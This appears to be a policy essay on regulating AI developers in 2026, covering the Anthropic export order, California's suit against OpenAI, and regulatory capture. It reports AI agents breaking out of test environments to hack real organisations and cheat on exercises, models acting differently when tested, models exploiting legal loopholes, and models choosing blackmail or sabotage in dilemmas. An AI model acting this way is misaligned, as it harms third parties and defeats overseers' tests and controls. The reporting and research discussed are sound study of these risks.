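Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would look for security risks in the models and address them, and tell the government about malicious activity. It would also work with officials on protocols, standards and releases, for future models as well as these two. The government has lifted the controls, but this last commitment gives it a continuing say in when Anthropic releases its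 products. The reported passages of the letter include no test that the models had to pass.

The government started near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid and then moved down to negotiation. This worked as a display of power. Anthropic complied the same day and then accepted duties that no statute imposed. After discussions with the government, OpenAI limited the early release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

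The order worked less well as a rule, because other developers could not learn from it which abilities in a model would trigger another order or what safeguards would prevent one. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters reported that it was the first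 suit by any state over the cyberattacks.

The state relies on two old legal ideas, unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

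Foreseeability is central to both claims. California Attorney General Bonta, in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the attack on choices made by people at OpenAI. The state alleges that they knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. Under this approach, the court does not have to decide whether an AI system can be at fault. It also counters in advance the defence that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do.

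California is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

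The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of the roughly 80 losses of control over its agents that OpenAI admitted, the two defendants would together owe about $400,000, which is less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If it instead counted misleading statements to customers, a million of them would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. California courts have counted this way before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

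Disgorgement, which makes a company give up the profit from a violation, changes Becker's condition. A company that loses its gain and also pays a penalty is deterred when p × (F + g) > g. With a $500 million gain and a $1 million penalty, p would have to exceed 99.8 percent. If the company only has to hand back the profit, getting caught leaves it no worse off than if it had obeyed, and it keeps the profit whenever it escapes. Disgorgement therefore adds deterrence mainly when a substantial penalty comes with it.

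In California's suit against OpenAI, a court order may matter more than the money. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of technology law, sees two possible benefits: a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

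Bonta says he needs discovery because OpenAI obstructed his investigation. The company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Two months before the suit, the company had published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency.

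OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. The state points to the June intrusion into an Australian government health portal. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

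The two sides also describe the 80 cases differently. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that the figure refers to losses of control that OpenAI reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The total could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a company. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by releasing the list of incidents.

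No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. About a week later, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta had restated his case, but it mentioned no new court action. Other authorities may follow. Myrow reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

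### Speed and discretion

The Commerce Department acted within days because it did not have to prove that Anthropic had broken a rule. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and still has to prove its case. Public nuisance suits can be very slow. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner, but frontier developers may replace their models several times before a trial ends.

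SB 53, the statute written specifically for AI, has so far played the smallest part. It gave the Midas Project specific grounds for a complaint, but the state's first big case rests on general business law and nuisance law. Those laws offer wider remedies, including court orders, which SB 53's penalty provision does not provide. They may also be politically safer. CBS News reported that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and a suit over misleading statements is harder to portray as AI regulation. The drawback is that neither law specifies how much monitoring an AI test requires, so OpenAI could not have looked it up beforehand and a court will have to decide afterwards.

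Officials also chose their targets. California named only OpenAI, although Anthropic's agents had broken into outside systems too, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. But a prosecutor may reasonably begin with the worst known case. Politics could just as easily have kept Bonta from suing, because AI companies and their investors have become very important to California's budget. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

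The June order gave officials far more discretion. Since the government published no standard and gave no full explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it was responding to a danger in the models, to its dispute with Anthropic or to both. Critics can fairly call such an order a failure of rules, even if it stops a dangerous product. Companies cannot comply in advance with a standard that nobody has written. They may learn that good relations with officials protect them better than good safety work. Developers may also fear that speaking openly about what their models can do will invite an order.

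A statute could let officials halt a model within hours and still require them to state their reasons, set an end date and defend the order before a judge. Defenders of improvisation can reply that Congress had passed no law for the purpose, and that a government which sees a serious threat can't wait for one. That is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a weaker one for leaving its conditions unwritten. The EU's urgent power to keep a model off the market comes closer to such a statute, because the law sets conditions for its use and the company can go to court. The Commission's willingness to use that power quickly remains untested.

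## When the AI system itself breaks or avoids the rules

An AI system can defeat a rule even when its developer wants to comply. It may act outside its instructions, or behave well only when it detects a test. It may also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating the rule's purpose, in which case nobody has broken the rule and there may be nothing to report.

### Acting outside instructions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets. Hugging Face also went to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company saw "no malicious intent"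 on OpenAI's part.

Delangue was talking about the people at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) attributes the attack itself to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. The company concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving its hacking exercises and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions, which would mean they were cheating on a test and had no wider aim.

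OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes planned changes to the company's research network and to how it trains and audits its models. According to the report, the guardrails on OpenAI's products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each, its model, Claude, had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude entered the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)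 also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately connected the model Mythos 5 to the internet and it took actions there that they had not authorised.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment after its own investigation and now blames two faults in the models. They read evidence selectively to justify carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which it calls recklessness.

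The company reached this view by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When the investigators made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was included in the exercise. When the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model had stopped unprompted when it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

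Investigators can rerun an AI system's decision with one fact changed, which no court can do with a human defendant. They can test whether the system would have stopped if the danger had been more obvious. This offers a way to define recklessness without settling whether the system has a mind. Investigators need the model and the full transcripts to run the test, and the developer holds both.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It could not identify a single root cause in the training. These conclusions are provisional because the company was investigating itself and had already changed its mind once. It has engaged METR to investigate independently.

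### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that detected its official test. In the United States, carmakers ran that test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation describing software that inferred a test from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on rollers. When it detected a test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

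Road tests exposed the deception, which repeating the official laboratory test would not have done. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

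A week after its notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under conditions found in normal driving, but not which conditions it would use. The European Union, which had already been preparing road tests, made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017.

An AI regulator could copy these changes by keeping some tests secret, disguising others as ordinary work and comparing the results with records of real use. But it would have a harder job than the EPA. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model can acquire a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, and the habit is harder to find in the model's parameters than in ordinary code. Realistic testing is also harder for AI than for cars, which can be driven on a road, because the regulator would have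 to build an imitation of a company's network that stays convincing through a day of an agent's work.

There is some evidence of such behaviour in current models. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment in which models could appear aligned with their developers' intended goals only while being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

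Tests can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a rebuilt version of the exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They may be more careful in a real network, or they may mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. We can't tell which from the 30 percent figure. Observing models in actual use would help, but recent models are harder to monitor.

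### Keeping to the letter of the rule

People found loopholes in rules long before AI did, but they needed expensive engineers and lawyers to do it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed below that limit, and the US government took a year to close the loophole.

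In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models find loopholes without being asked. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 used real rules, on matters such as securities trading and drug patents, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented systems with a planted loophole, and the last 20 retold those invented systems in fictional worlds.

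The model read the rules and the scoring scheme, then wrote a strategy. A second model translated the strategy into actions and calculated the score. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After each round, they prohibited every successful loophole, and any strategy that broke a prohibition scored nothing.

The researchers had removed amendments from the real rules, and the trained model's strategies matched 61.25 percent of those amendments. On drug patents, its early strategies corresponded to a 2003 reform and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and its later ones to bills that Congress has not passed. The main model, Qwen3-30B, is far smaller than a frontier model.

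Some of these matches probably come from memory, because the loopholes are on the public record and the model may have read about them. The untrained model matched 53.75 percent when it wrote as many strategies as the trained one, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, where memory should help less, the untrained model matched more than the trained one, 60.6 percent against 52.1. The study is therefore better evidence that models can find loopholes than that reward training makes them do it.

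Its result on penalties matters more for enforcement. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Becker's formula suggests that this is because the probability of punishment is close to zero when conduct is formally legal, so a larger fine barely raises the expected penalty.

The models kept finding loopholes despite new prohibitions, including in the five systems where the researchers continued for 100 rounds. Later strategies often repeated an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the new prohibition. The models almost never refused the work, since nothing in the request sounded harmful. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes.

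Liu and colleagues regard their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. They simulated the institutions, used AI models to do the scoring, and did not test frontier models or defences such as review by human lawyers.

Legislators have long dealt with loopholes by adding a broad standard to the precise rule. Many tax codes, for example, let courts disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Broad standards make the law harder to predict, as with the general business law that California is using against OpenAI. Liu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also use a model to look for loopholes in a draft rule before adopting it, and have human experts check what the model finds.

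### Can punishment deter an AI system?

The state could deter an AI system in the way Becker described only if it had something to take from the system. Shutdown is the closest equivalent to a fine or prison.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that the threat of shutdown does not deter a system that already expects to be shut down. Companies routinely replace models with better ones, and have a strong reason to retrain or switch off a model whose goals differ from theirs. In Becker's formula, F is the difference between what happens to offenders who are caught and what would have happened to them anyway, so F is zero if the system would be shut down either way.

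Training a model by giving bad behaviour a low reward resembles punishment, but it works by changing the system itself, whereas deterrence changes only an offender's calculations. Salib and Goldstein also write about future systems that plan strategically around their own survival. OpenAI and Anthropic describe agents fixed on finishing a task, and a threat of punishment may not affect such an agent at all.

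If threats don't deter the system, the law can punish its developer, require the system to be designed to obey the law, or give the system something to lose.

### Holding the developer responsible

Current law and California's suit both take the first course. The incidents of 2026 support that approach fairly well. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI ran its test without the guardrails it had on its products. Companies can pay for such precautions, and a large enough penalty gives them a reason to do so.

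Penalties are less effective against faults that the developer cannot find. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, and a fine would not have helped the company work out where to look. But a developer that can't make a system safe can still decide not to run it, or to run it only in isolation. Holding the developer responsible for the outcome gives it a reason to do so, even when the technical problem has no solution. OpenAI has already paused some training after incidents.

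In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) support liability but doubt that it is enough. Lawless conduct by a capable agent may be hard to detect and its cause hard to prove, and the company may be unable to pay. They worry most about governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. In one of their examples, a prison warden deceives the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses their sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison, that law would not apply to it, because it is not a "person", and in a state with strong immunity the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

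Salib and Goldstein predict that laws aimed at people will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. Their prediction concerns systems more capable than today's. While a company still trains the model, pays for its computers and can turn it off, the law can hold that company responsible.

### Building obedience into the system

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers or users to ensure that agents are designed to fulfil them. They compare this with a speed bump, which slows drivers without the need for fines. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and civil servants sometimes must.

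They contrast this with the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. They call an agent built on that model an AI henchman. It would break the law for its user whenever it expected the advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. Unlike with people, developers can choose what dispositions to train into an agent, and governments can refuse to use agents with bad ones.

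For government work that could threaten life or liberty, O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They are less certain about private companies, which might only have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's most unusual legal feature, that agents would have duties without the full rights of a legal person, and looks for a precedent in Spanish law.

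The proposal is more realistic than older proposals to translate statutes into computer code, because current models can read laws written in ordinary language. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default, since nobody can yet reliably make an AI system keep to any set of constraints.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how far training reduced misconduct in fictional dilemmas where earlier Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

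The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases close to the test had improved the test score but not behaviour on separate audits. A regulator should be wary of such training because it makes the test score a less reliable guide to behaviour, which is also why the EPA stopped relying on a single published test.

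Other experiments also suggest that principles carry over to new situations better than drills do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the rules meant to govern them. This changed what the models learned from identical training afterwards. OpenAI reports that training for beneficial traits improved behaviour in areas the training had not covered and made models harder to steer towards harm.

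These results come from researchers who work at or are supported by the companies that build the models, and they concern ethics and character more than law. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic had been revising its safety training along the lines Kutasov and colleagues describe, but Mythos 5 still behaved recklessly. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier agent will obey a whole body of law under pressure in settings its training never covered.

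An agent could also exploit loopholes. The strategies that Liu and colleagues collected complied with the wording of the rules, so an agent could produce them and still pass a narrow test of lawfulness. A useful test would have to cover a law's purpose, which lawyers dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts can at least settle such disputes about the law, while ethics has no equivalent. They also accept that even a well-designed agent will sometimes break the law.

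### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose that future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. Their proposal covers artificial general intelligence, which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They assume that such a system plans strategically, has goals that partly conflict with ours, and has some chance, but no certainty, of winning a conflict with us.

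They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, an attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

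Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks too. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a legal threat against the AI doesn't change it, because humans already intend to do the AI as much harm as they can.

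Trade could change it. If an AI can sell a medical discovery for computing power and rely on courts to enforce the deal, peace becomes more valuable with every exchange. Suppose that trade raises the value of peace to V for each side and leaves the other numbers unchanged. If a side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability q, keeping it too is the better choice when

q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

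Each side has to think peace more likely than not when V is 6,000, but a one-in-six chance is enough when V is 10,000. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If AIs could own property, the state could also use ordinary penalties, such as fining them or making their rights depend on good behaviour.

They would withhold other rights. An AI with a right to copy itself could soon outnumber humans, and a right to improve itself could upset the balance of power that the bargain depends on. Broad privacy rights would let an AI develop dangerous abilities in secret. They take no firm position on political rights.

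Whether the bargain would hold depends largely on assumptions that nobody can test yet. It fails if humans eventually have nothing to offer that an AI wants. An AI could also use its property to gather the means for a later attack, though Salib and Goldstein argue that continued trade would usually be worth more to it. They also treat all AI systems as one player and all humans as another, which leaves out rival companies and governments that might arm their own systems.

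The proposal would also do little about current agents. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models pursued their immediate task and showed no sign of longer-term goals that money could serve, so owning property would not have given them a reason to stop. If a later system did have such goals, a court that wanted to fine it would first have to find its assets and decide which of several hundred identical agents owned them.

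## How regulated industries come to steer their regulators

A company can also escape a rule by shaping the rule or the agency that applies it. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises at the public's expense, often without anyone breaking the law. George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

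### Stigler's argument

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, began with governments' power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can profit from that power through subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against rival products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry if it could have kept newcomers out.

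Voters tolerate such a policy because it costs each of them little. The $5 billion came to $25 each for roughly 200 million Americans. Even a voter certain of defeating the quotas alone would have gained only $25, too little to justify an evening of reading about oil. A refiner with $100 million at stake could sensibly spend up to $10 million to raise its chance of keeping the quotas by ten percentage points.

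Elections correct this imbalance poorly because voters can't vote on oil quotas separately, only for a representative who decides hundreds of matters. If the representative refuses favours to ten industries, all ten will back a more obliging successor, while most of the voters who benefited will not notice. Parties need votes and money, and an organised industry can help with both. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

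The evidence for this was uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains. The limit was 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across 48 states, three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks: how many trucks farmers owned, how far the railways typically carried freight, and how good the roads were. A similar analysis of licensing for occupations such as barbers and dentists gave weak results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

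In the trucking case, the regulated industry lost because the railways had better political connections. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that the best-organised group will win, which may not be the regulated one.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later took the less absolute view that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the expense more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

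Later researchers described quieter ways of steering officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues collected many of them in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Officials often depend on companies for information, and a company can choose what to tell them or overwhelm them with technical detail. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook because they mix with its people or look up to its experts. They may also hope to work there. An AI regulator is exposed to all these pressures, since it relies on developers for information and competes with them for specialists.

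### Telling capture from agreement

A rule that suits an industry does not prove regulatory capture, because the industry may be right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence of what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

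This test is hard to meet. The tenfold cut in SB 53's maximum penalty, for example, clearly suits developers. But to call it capture, a critic would have to show that the higher penalty was better for the public, and that legislators lowered it because developers pressed them to rather than for another reason, such as avoiding another veto.

An industry can also benefit from a decision it had no part in. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. If the panel never meets, AI companies may face less scrutiny.

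Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident of 2011 is a better-documented case of capture than anything yet known in AI.

### Two studies of bank examiners

Bank inspections are an unusually good way to compare regulators. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. They apply the same rules and score the bank from 1 to 5, with 5 the most serious concern. The schedule determines who comes next, so a troubled bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner.

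*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The two differed most in scoring the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

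The leniency probably did harm. The gap between federal and state scores was larger in states where more banks failed. At individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of later falling to a score of 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they cannot show cause and effect from these patterns, and in the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* they write only that such differences "may" make regulation less effective.

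State regulators complained that two of the study's four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the federal supervisors it covered, according to the article *Sumit Agarwal*. But examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a separate agency, were also stricter than the states, making 60 percent of the downgrades at the banks they shared with state examiners.

State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half, which suggests that they were trying to protect local jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. They were less lenient in states where examiners often moved to jobs in finance, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were angling for those jobs. State agencies were easier on bigger banks, which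 pay them higher fees, but bigger banks also employ more people and are harder to examine, so it is unclear whether the fees were the reason.

The study makes a fair case, by Carpenter and Moss's test, that state supervision fell short of the public interest in sound banks, but it finds little sign that the banks caused this.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied careers more directly. They used CVs from a professional networking website to follow about 34,000 people who had worked for a bank regulator as they changed jobs between 1988 and 2013. They measured regulators' strictness by counting severe public orders against banks, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, in each state and year.

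Slightly more officials left bank regulators for the private sector when their agency was being strict, and many more people joined the agency. If officials earned future jobs by going easy on banks, fewer should have left at such times. Lucca and colleagues think "regulatory schooling" is a better explanation, meaning that strict or complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. That creates a different temptation, to favour needlessly complicated rules.

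Lucca and colleagues describe their own test as "admittedly naïve". It follows thousands of employees, most of whom have little power, so a few senior officials could trade favours for jobs without affecting the totals. They cite Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later joined the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year.

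Regulators also have trouble keeping staff. About 88 percent of those who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. For this reason, Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* warns that limiting moves between regulators and banks may make it harder to keep the best people. Federal law already makes some examiners wait a year before accepting pay from a bank, and a much longer ban might deter the specialists agencies most need.

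### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues officials discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

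Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had written mostly about rules that keep competitors out. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Without more agreement on the goals, it is hard to say when policy has departed from the public interest. The interviews took place before California or New York had passed its frontier AI law, so they are better evidence of what the experts feared than of what happened to any law.

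In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to conference sponsorship, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. Their labels matched exactly in only 21 articles and did not overlap at all in 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion.

The results depend heavily on the source of the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the Reuters articles.

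The 249 instances include exaggerating what AI can do and complaining in public about unfair rules, which a company can do without changing any official's mind, so the figure is not a count of decisions that companies changed. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their count can show which tactics reporters notice and how companies defend them. The most common defence, in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The count also points to individual cases worth investigating. For example, Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral.

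Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked more closely at one mechanism, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. If companies were doing this, their comments should have contained a lot of technical material. But at equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which represent businesses, also cited more than the businesses themselves.

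Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. But companies have other channels, such as private meetings. A developer can also influence officials with test results that nobody else has, and these need no citation.

### Lobbying, election money and the midterms

Companies are trying to influence policy. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. According to Birhane and colleagues, Elon Musk, the founder of the developer xAI, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 elections. They add that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped form a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.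 It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

A company's influence has to be judged by changes in policy rather than by its spending. The chip designer Nvidia obtained such a change in December 2025. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

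The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Policy on the chip sales moved towards what Nvidia wanted, and the company's part in the change is on record. But the administration and many lawmakers disagree on Carpenter and Moss's first question, whether selling the chips harms the public interest. Nvidia's success was also fragile. In November, amid a scandal over Huang's conduct and the company's dealings with Megaspeed, House leaders of both parties backed new limits on chip exports, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

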